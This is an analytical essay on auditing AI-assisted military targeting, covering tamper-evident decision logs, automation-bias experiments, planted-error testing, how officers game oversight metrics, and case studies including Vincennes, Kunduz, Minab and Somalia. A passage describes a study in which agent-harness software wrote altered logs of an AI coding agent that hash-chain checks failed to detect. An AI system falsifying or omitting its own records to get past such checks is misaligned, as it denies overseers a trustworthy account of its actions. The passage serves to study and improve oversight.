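Storage cost is a minor factor in deciding how long to keep the records. At 24 gigabytes a day, saved screens take up about nine terabytes a year, which fits on a shelf of disks, though drone video would take far more. A stronger reason to delete records is that every copy could be stolen. However, families, journalists and prosecutors may take years to identify a strike, and they would need the records then. Records of rejected targets also need to be kept, because nobody can judge from approvals alone whether a cell was careless.

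When a record expires, *aiAuthZ* destroys the encrypted content but keeps the fingerprints and the fact and outcome of each decision. The chain stays intact and records the deletion. A commander could abuse scheduled deletion to make an embarrassing picture unreadable. Deletion should therefore require two people from outside the unit, and any complaint about a strike should suspend the deletion.

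Who should keep the logs depends on which party one distrusts. Wei and Shu worry mainly about the supplier, so they want the state to own the logs. They use the term "audit asymmetry" for the situation in which a military can see a model only through the company's documentation and interface. The dispute over Claude provides a practical argument for state ownership, since a supplier expelled by the government has little reason to keep helping government investigators.

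State ownership doesn't protect the record from the state, though. A unit shouldn't hold the only copy of the evidence about its own strikes, so an inspector general or a military court could keep another. The supplier's log would also be a useful check, because a company whose servers run the model may keep a copy of each request and answer that no officer can edit. On a classified network that the government runs, such a copy may not exist unless the contract requires one.

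### What an intact log can't show

These measures only protect entries from later changes. If the strike director writes "no sign of a family" without having looked, the system will preserve that statement, and it will have no record of a strike that the cell never entered.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the software that runs AI coding agents and writes their logs. The study added a hash chain to one such program and made the program write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Another program, used as released, left out some of the model's instructions in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the log showed that they were missing.

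When the researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records, panels of three people reading carefully identified 37 per cent of the altered copies but also flagged 10 per cent of the genuine ones. In one set of runs, comparing the records with a separate log of the traffic to and from the model, kept outside the program, exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The records came from coding agents, but a hash chain works the same way in a targeting cell.

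Zhao proves the general result with an argument that applies easily to strikes. A cell might carry out 12 strikes in one night, all with valid approvals. Or it might carry out the same 12 and a thirteenth that nobody approved, and leave the thirteenth out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, and every signature, chain and timestamp would check out. Anyone who reads only the log and concludes that every strike had approval will be wrong in the second case, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". *Mandato*'s promise that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator can therefore hold only for entries that reached the log.

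Confirming the claim requires a record that shows every strike and that the cell doesn't write. The aircraft's weapons computer or the armoury's count of bombs could provide it. A headquarters needs the same kind of record to catch attacks that bypassed the gate. A single bomb without an approval would disprove the claim, as long as the approval log is complete for that period. If the server lost an hour of data, the approval may have existed, so Zhao would report the lost hour as a record-keeping failure rather than an unauthorised strike.

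These comparisons work because a bomb leaves evidence in several places. There is hardly any evidence of the strike director's examination of the picture at 02:58 outside her own account, so we need a different kind of test to find out whether officers weigh what they approve.

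## Testing whether approvals reflect real judgment

According to Colonel Hale's record, the drone image arrived at 02:58:05 and she signed at 03:00:05. She may have studied the roof and the yard, or she may have simply signed after seeing that the reviewer was satisfied. One approval record can't show which she did, however well the system protects it, but a few hundred can reveal habits. An exercise with deliberately false recommendations can reveal whether officers notice errors.

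### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to say whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

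People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting, so a half-day introduction to AI might be worse for officers than no course.

But these participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the result may be weak evidence about trained analysts.

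Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for civilians.

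The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524, and the paper's count is 516). If so, it includes cadets who were right from the start, agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

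Overriding a correct system can be disastrous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. The opposite mistake, trusting a system that was wrong, contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to units that relied on the automatic settings by default.

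The cadet study was quite unlike a real strike cell. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, took a median of 12 minutes, and worked alone with nothing at stake. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the gap between cadets and civilians but say they can't prove it.

Participants did much worse when the decision was whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images, some marked as enemy and some as civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. They heard a robot's assessment, answered again, and then decided whether to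 fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with people, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62 per cent of the time. On their own they had been right in 72 per cent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. They still used a little judgment, because reversing 58 per cent of their identifications regardless of who was right would have lowered their accuracy to about 46 per cent. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, which suggests that an on-screen disclaimer does little good.

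Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't design the task to model real military procedure. Participants also had only their own memory to check against, whereas the cadets could compare each plane with a printed guide. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results. It also suggests that Hale was more at risk of deferring to the machine at 02:47, when she had no access to the partner's files, than at 02:58, when she had a picture of her own.

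A third experiment, described in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), concerned values. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The proportion was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again.

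No group answered the dilemma again without advice, so some of the cadets may have changed their minds on their own. The dilemma also had no correct answer, but proportionality judgments are similar, since the data can't settle whether three expected deaths are excessive. If advice can change the answers of half a group on such a question, an officer should write down her own view of proportionality before she sees anyone else's, including the software's.

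### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claim about careless approval in a real war concerns Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the army was relying heavily on target lists produced with AI. According to the report, officers approved recommendations after about 20 seconds, and the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

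The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Cove quotes the military as calling the figures "baseless in fact" and saying they reflected "a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law".

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20 seconds. In a footnote that cites a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the early reports of operators having only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the approvals reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the responsibility lies higher up. An officer can take all the time she likes and still approve wrong names if the rules tell her that 90 per cent is good enough. The reporting put up to 37,000 people on the list, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong names. (That counts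 names, not strikes or deaths.)

Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute from public information. Nadibaidze and colleagues say that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force. The figure of 20 seconds might cover the whole human examination of a name, or only the final signature after analysts had spent a day on the file. A military with good logs could publish the median time staff spent at each step without exposing any source, and that would support its case better than a denial.

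### Approval at machine speed

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None is from the Pentagon or Palantir, so Congress heard no reply from the people who run the system.

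Advocacy groups had already asked for more than a human signature. In a June letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked that the person who approves a target have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The same month, in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for speed and scale to stay within the "cognitive capacities of users".

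A commander can calculate how much time reviewers have for each recommendation. Maven's two headline figures, a cell of 20 people and 1,000 recommendations an hour, come from separate claims, but together they would leave each person 72 seconds per recommendation.

Even 72 seconds overstates the time available, because it assumes that all 20 people do nothing but decide. If only three of them have authority to approve, each approver has 10.8 seconds, which is less time than it takes to type a one-sentence reason.

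The calculation is more useful for setting a limit on the flow of recommendations. If a proper check takes six minutes, 20 people can do 200 an hour, so a commander who wants proper checks has to hold the flow to that rate. By this measure, the actual pace of Epic Fury would have been manageable. At about 14 targets an hour, a single cell of 20 would have had about 86 minutes of combined working time per target. On the first day, when there were more than 1,000 targets, it would have had a little under 29 minutes for each. Neither figure allows for the time staff spent on recommendations they rejected.

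*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Legislators could also usefully ask how many recommendations each approver handled in the busiest hour of the war.

### What the logs can measure

The decision record already holds most of what an inspector needs to look for reflexive approval. No single measure is reliable, but some are much better than others.

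The obvious measure is the time from display to decision, but it depends heavily on where the clock starts. Hale's record shows 12 minutes and 55 seconds from the proposal to her approval, but only two minutes from the arrival of the picture that decided the case. A long time may include a phone call about something else. Comparing one officer's times across cases is more informative. If she spends 15 seconds on a tank in an open field and 15 seconds on a building near a clinic, she probably isn't adjusting her effort to the difficulty.

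A record of which evidence an officer opened is better, because it can at least show what she did not check. Suppose the age of the image appears only in a second tab, and she opened that tab in 3 of 200 cases. Unless somebody told her the dates, she approved the other 197 without knowing how old the images were. Opening the tab doesn't prove that she read it.

Written reasons help if they contain something the model didn't supply. Hale wrote that she saw antennas and army vehicles, and an inspector can check that against the picture. "Valid military target" is too general to check this way. A program can easily count how many of an officer's reasons repeat each other word for word or copy the model's summary.

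Officers can be compared only if they get similar cases, so the software should assign recommendations at random where the work allows. Suppose one officer then accepts 196 of 200 and another accepts 170 of 200. A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance, so the commander can infer from the log that the outcome depends on who is on shift. The log doesn't show which officer is right, since the first may be careless or the second too cautious. Giving both officers the same 20 files, without letting them confer, would show which cases they disagree on.

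The most revealing measure may be whether the acceptance rate falls when the evidence gets worse. If a cell accepts 98 per cent of recommendations whether the images are from last week or last year, the age of the image isn't affecting its decisions. The cadets would have done well on this measure, since they trusted a tested adviser more than an untested one.

### What 98 per cent can hide

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to compute and the hardest to interpret. Here are three invented cells that each accept 980 of 1,000 recommendations:

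| Cell | Wrong recommendations | What the officers reject | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful officers | 20 | The 20 wrong ones | 0 |
| Good model, officers who reject at random | 20 | 20, nearly all of them correct | About 20 |
| Poor model, inattentive officers | 200 | 20 of the wrong ones | 180 |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that officers catch, and f the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake. The acceptance rate is then:

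A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

The log supplies A, but the other three values are unknown, and many combinations of them give 98 per cent. An official who cites a high acceptance rate as proof that the model works is assuming that c is high, and a critic who cites it as proof of rubber-stamping is assuming that e is high.

We should also expect a high approval rate late in the process, because analysts, a reviewer and a lawyer have had the chance to remove bad recommendations before they reach the strike director. If the analysts at the first step also accept 98 per cent, there is more reason to worry, because nobody has filtered the recommendations before them.

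A change in the acceptance rate is easier to interpret than the rate alone. If a cell's acceptance rate rises from 90 to 98 per cent in the week when its workload doubles, and neither the model nor the area has changed, the officers are probably checking recommendations less carefully.

### Planting false recommendations

Testers can measure c by planting a known number of errors. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In a targeting exercise, the controllers would mix false recommendations with ordinary ones and count how many of the false ones the officers reject.

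Suppose they plant 40 and the officers catch 34. The catch rate is 85 per cent, but with only 40 cases luck plays a large part. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 0.82 ± 0.11, or about 71 to 93 per cent. If a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, officers who catch 93 per cent of errors would miss one or two, and officers who catch 71 per cent would miss about six. A commander who needs a more precise estimate has to plant more errors. If officers catch 340 out of 400, the range narrows to about 81 to 88 per cent.

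The formula assumes that the 40 cases are independent. If four officers each see the same ten false recommendations, the exercise has tested only ten errors, and the true uncertainty is wider. If the 40 cases are spread over eight officers, each officer sees only five, so the results show little about any individual officer.

Controllers also have to count the correct recommendations that officers reject. Otherwise an officer could score 40 out of 40 by rejecting everything, which in a real war would leave enemy rocket launchers firing. If the exercise included 360 correct recommendations and the officers rejected 36 of them, f is 10 per cent. The commander can then judge whether catching 85 per cent of the errors justifies losing that many correct recommendations.

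To test attention, a planted error has to be one that a careful officer could find. The controllers might use a year-old image, two reports based on the same photograph, or coordinates for the building next door. If nothing in the file reveals the mistake, missing it isn't inattention. Kahn and colleagues left out their harder rounds for this reason when they measured automation bias. A few undetectable errors are still worth including, because they show commanders which mistakes even careful review can't catch.

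Realistic tests take a lot of time because false recommendations have to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An exercise in which one recommendation in ten is false keeps everybody alert, so their results will look better than their normal performance. Planting one in 50 is more realistic, but 40 false recommendations then require 2,000 in all. At six minutes each, that is 200 hours of officers' time, which would be easier to find in ordinary training over several months than in one exercise.

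A planted target must never be able to reach a live weapon, so the release service must block these files without relying on anyone to recognise them. Officers should always learn afterwards which recommendations were false, because the training is harmful if they leave still believing that a planted clinic was a headquarters. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports civilian experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after its help ended.

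The measured rate is c in the rule for deciding when to escalate. A cautious commander would set c to 0.71, the bottom of the range, rather than 0.85.

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its design resembles a planted-error test, but it measured cadets looking at drawings of planes. The same measurement in a working strike cell would be more valuable than any of the experiments, and armed forces have the means to make it.

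### How people beat the measures

Once officers know what headquarters is measuring, the measurements start to change for reasons unrelated to the officers' judgment. Suppose a general worries that officers approve recommendations too quickly and has the software disable the approve button for the first 30 seconds. Within a week, approvals will probably cluster at 31 seconds. The officers are waiting for the button, perhaps while reading something else, so the average approval time rises without any increase in thought. The general also can no longer tell which officers would have approved in five seconds.

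Officers will game the other measures too. If headquarters counts opened tabs, they will click through all of them without reading. If it expects a certain share of rejections, they will reject a few unimportant targets. If it checks whether the reasons they give are repetitive, someone will ask a language model to write 50 different ones.

Most of these tricks can be detected. Genuine decision times vary, with some difficult cases taking much longer, so a cluster just above the minimum is easy to see on a chart. Opening tabs in the same order at the same interval does not resemble reading. Keeping the measures out of officers' performance reports also gives officers less reason to use these tricks. An inspector who finds that nobody opens the second tab should first ask for the image date to be moved to the front screen, which would do more good than a reprimand.

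Planting false recommendations makes a test harder to game, but not impossible. Officers on one shift will warn the next. They will also notice if planted files lack a tasking number or always arrive at the same time of day. A commander who wants a good result may schedule the test for his best shift in a quiet week. People from outside the unit should therefore choose the dates, write the false recommendations and keep the list of them.

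### Watching the system instead of the target

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point that the effort spent on making individual approval work is misplaced. His argument isn't the academy's official view.

Santoro asks the reader to imagine that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see one, which may carry explosives or vegetables. The usual case for human judgment is that a person can read the context, such as how the van moves and what is normal on that street. Santoro replies that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can put them into a model. If they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress. The novelty of combat doesn't strengthen the case for human judgment either, because a situation too strange for a model trained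 on a great deal of data will probably also defeat a tired operator who has a few seconds to decide.

Any rule for attacking vans also has to trade missed threats against dead civilians. Santoro thinks people should fix this balance in advance, in doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't vary with whoever is on duty. During operations, they would watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, such as strange outputs or a drift in what it attacks, and step in then rather than question individual decisions.

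Much of the evidence supports his view. Random advice from a robot reversed most people's decisions about killing, and half of a group of cadets changed their minds about civilian lives when an adviser suggested it. An error in a shared map may also look plausible in every file, so only someone looking across all the files would notice that 30 targets in one district all came from the same survey.

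But Santoro's division of labour is hard to square with the law of war, because Article 57 requires all feasible checks on the target of each attack. Using a system that is right 98 per cent of the time doesn't meet that duty for a building that someone could easily have checked. Santoro could answer that designers who build in good verification are helping to meet the duty, and that nothing more is feasible when a van is two seconds away. That seems right for the van, but the answer fails for the hypothetical building because there were 15 minutes and a drone available to check it.

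His argument assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. Where that holds, an override replaces a calculation with a guess, and he is probably right to distrust it. But at 02:58 Hale had a picture that the model had never received. Only rereading the model's file adds little, so an individual check is most useful when the reviewer brings in new information.

Monitoring outcomes also finds errors late. Suppose a model that normally picks a wrong target 2 per cent of the time has deteriorated to 10 per cent. At the normal rate, 50 strikes would produce one error on average, and the chance of four or more would be less than 2 per cent. A monitor might therefore reasonably raise the alarm at the fourth error, when the force has already hit four wrong buildings. The alarm could come even later, because it often takes weeks to learn what each building was. Watching the inputs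 is faster, because a monitor who sees the share of old images jump from 5 to 30 per cent can stop the system before anyone fires.

Human monitors also have the weakness he wants to design around. Psychologists distinguish following a wrong alert from missing a problem because no alert came. The cadets did well in the test by Kahn and colleagues, but it covered only wrong alerts. It did not test whether they would miss a problem when no alert came, which is the error that someone watching a mostly reliable system is likely to make.

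Santoro calls design and monitoring complementary, and a force can add individual approval wherever there is time to review each strike. A named officer can review a strike on a building, but when the target is a launcher that will drive away in a minute, limits set in advance and an alert monitor may be the best safeguards available. In both cases, the force can test the people it relies on. To test a monitor, the controllers of an exercise would make the model gradually worse without telling anyone, then count the simulated strikes that occur before somebody stops it.

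## Using the record when a strike goes wrong

Suppose that three days after Colonel Hale's strike, neighbours report nine deaths instead of the three she expected. They say the building was a command post, but that a family of six lived in its basement. An investigator has to find out how she came to approve the attack and whether anyone could have stopped it.

### Reconstructing the decision

He begins by suspending scheduled deletion to preserve the evidence. He collects the drone video first, because units often record over it, and then the radio recordings, the aircraft's data and the partner's logs. He also asks the partner to keep a copy of the model as it was that night, before another update replaces it. If the unit stored sealed hashes of its entries elsewhere, he can use them to check whether anyone has changed the entries since.

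Next he puts every event on one clock. The aircraft's computer gives 03:01:20 for the release and 03:01:45 for the impact, but the drone's video shows the explosion at 03:01:58, so the drone's clock was 13 seconds fast. The video also shows a child in the doorway at 03:00:15, which would be ten seconds after Hale signed at 03:00:05. The corrected time is 03:00:02, three seconds before Hale signed.

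That seems to count against Hale until the investigator establishes what each person saw. She was looking at the still picture from 02:58, while the live video was playing on the drone operator's screen in another building. The investigator interviews Hale and the operator separately, before either sees his timeline, because people tend to fit their memories to an account they have heard. He also has to set aside, as far as he can, what he knows about the family, because the law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

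The task force order gave Hale authority for the strike. The operator had the right to stop it and had 78 seconds to do so before release. The investigator asks whether the operator noticed the child and whether he had a working line to the aircraft.

The investigator then compares the approval with the action. The order has the same fingerprint as the version Hale signed, the crater is on the approved aim point, and the armoury has one fewer bomb. The crew did what she approved, so the failure was either in the approval or in what happened between the approval and the release.

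Finally, he runs the case through every escalation threshold again. A reviewer had examined the label, but two warnings about the model and the partner's data were still open when Hale signed. The order didn't specify whether she could approve with warnings open. The estimate of three deaths covered only the neighbours, as the method requires for a purely military target, so the family could not trigger any threshold.

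He might reasonably conclude that Hale's decision was sound given what she could see, and that the unit was wrong to give her a still picture while live video was running. Two of the best-documented mistakes in American military history, neither involving modern AI, show how much such a conclusion depends on the surviving evidence.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, and his team could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

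Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and that its transponder had sent a military code they associated with an F-14 fighter. The tapes showed that the aircraft climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet, and that it sent only a civilian code.

The investigators thought an operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, which civilian and military planes shared, and picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there. They found no technical explanation for the altitude. They pointed instead to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data by people who already believed an F-14 was attacking them.

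Later analysts suggested a simpler cause. During the flight, the American ships' linked computers gave the airliner a new track number, then reassigned its old number to a distant American plane that was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the American plane's altitude instead of the airliner's. If that happened, a recommendation to train crews to handle stress would miss much of the problem. An investigator choosing between the two explanations needs to know what each officer typed and saw on screen.

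Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as having overridden a correct identification. That simplifies the case, because Aegis recorded the plane's height and codes but didn't identify it as civilian. The crew had to work that out under fire, and some of them got it wrong.

The captain, Will Rogers, consulted his superior, the task force commander, and told him that he intended to fire unless the plane turned away. The commander agreed but told Rogers to warn the plane first. The commander had only the ship's mistaken description to go on, so his approval added a more senior officer's authority but no new information.

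### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly occupied.

The military investigation found a series of failures before the first shot. The crew had taken off more than an hour early to help troops in contact, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft's electronic link failed, so it couldn't send video. After the crew moved away from a suspected missile threat, the targeting system placed the coordinates they had received in an open field. They then picked the nearest large building that roughly matched the description.

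General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, set out what headquarters knew when he presented the findings that November:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:07 | The crew tells its headquarters at Bagram that it is about to fire, and gives the hospital's coordinates |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:20 | An officer at Bagram takes a call from MSF saying that its hospital is under attack |
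| 02:37 | Headquarters realises the mistake, by which time the gunship has stopped firing |

Headquarters therefore had both the coordinates and the no-strike list a minute before the attack, but nobody compared them. A computer could have compared them in less than a second, which is probably the best practical argument for the automatic checks in an approval gate.

The 17 minutes after the telephone call are harder to excuse. Campbell blamed the missing video and electronic communications, and a belief that troops on the ground were in immediate danger. The staff had to connect a charity's report about a hospital with a gunship that they thought was attacking another building. They would not have needed to make that connection under a rule that any report of a protected site under fire halts every attack in the area until somebody has matched the locations.

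MSF's own review gives a different length for the attack. Its staff said the shooting went on for around an hour, and at 02:52 MSF's office in Kabul received a message from the NATO mission whose sender still didn't know what had happened. The gunship's firing log should show when the shooting stopped, but messages, calls and testimony are needed to establish when each officer at headquarters understood what was happening.

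Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The report found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this wasn't a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Central Command disciplined 16 people, one of them a general, through measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but court-martialed nobody.

### Minab: what is established

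The attack on the school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, is the first major case in which investigators have to examine a modern AI system's part in a mistake. The facts about the site are reasonably secure because outsiders can check them on satellite images. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International's analysis dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

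The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility when the article appeared in September. Within days of the attack, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). A UN fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion in September, using the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". It called the attack a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

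The timing of the strikes is still unclear. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions expert who studied images for Reuters thought several weapons had hit the school and the base at nearly the same time. Investigators should be able to resolve this from the missiles' launch records. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, they also have to ask whether anyone looked at the school in between.

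The death toll varies with the source:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave 150 students in the first week.
- UN experts first reported at least 165 schoolgirls, and later UN statements referred to 168 people, including teachers, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*.
- Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180 in March, as Fox News reported. An Iranian-American journalist told the outlet that nobody independent of the government had confirmed them.
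- Breaking Defense gave at least 175.
- The Los Angeles Times gave more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children.
- In November, Iran's Press TV gave 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

Some of these figures count only pupils and others count everyone, which explains part of the spread. They also aren't independent, since the UN's later figure and Iran's may well come from the same local records.

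### Minab: what officials allege about old data and AI

Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg published the same findings, and later reports mostly repeat them, so the many articles provide little independent confirmation.

According to these officials, the military had identified the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard facility and never corrected the entry. An analyst reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff loaded the old classification into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, when it had once taken hours.

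The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true, since the software may have met its specification while its users believed that it checked dates. The saved screens would show whether the age of the intelligence was visible, and the training material might explain why users believed this. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The function helps to prevent another strike like the one at Minab, but its addition doesn't prove that the earlier version had a defect.

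Up-to-date images might not have been enough either. The evaluation company Vals gave AI models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The researchers sometimes asked for three targets, which may have pushed the models to choose something. The test shows that current models can make this mistake, but not that any of them made it in February.

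The Pentagon announced a formal command investigation in March and put a general from outside Central Command in charge. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, although investigators had already interviewed service members. But the officials quoted in September said the full investigation had been all but complete for several months. The two accounts may concern separate reviews.

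According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, sources said in mid-October that advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. No report was publicly known by the start of December.

### Somalia: harm before and after Maven

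A single case can't show whether AI makes mistakes more common. Airwars tried to answer that broader question in November 2026 by comparing harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. According to Katrina Manson's book, the military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years on either side of that date, using Airwars' records of strikes that people attributed to the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

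| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rate also rose by about a third, to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in four.

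Maven may still have affected the number of strikes, since the project aimed to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-level commanders could approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI.

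The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, and that a Somali official's reference to "international partners" doesn't always mean Americans. According to The Intercept (2020), U.S. Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, even though it had tracked reports alleging at least 18 in the first half of 2019 alone.

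None of these sources can link particular strikes in Somalia to Maven's output, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The study therefore supports its cautious finding that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, but it can't show that AI increased harm.

Shabibi describes one strike reportedly linked to Maven, in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were labourers on their way home. Maven's role became public seven years later through Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

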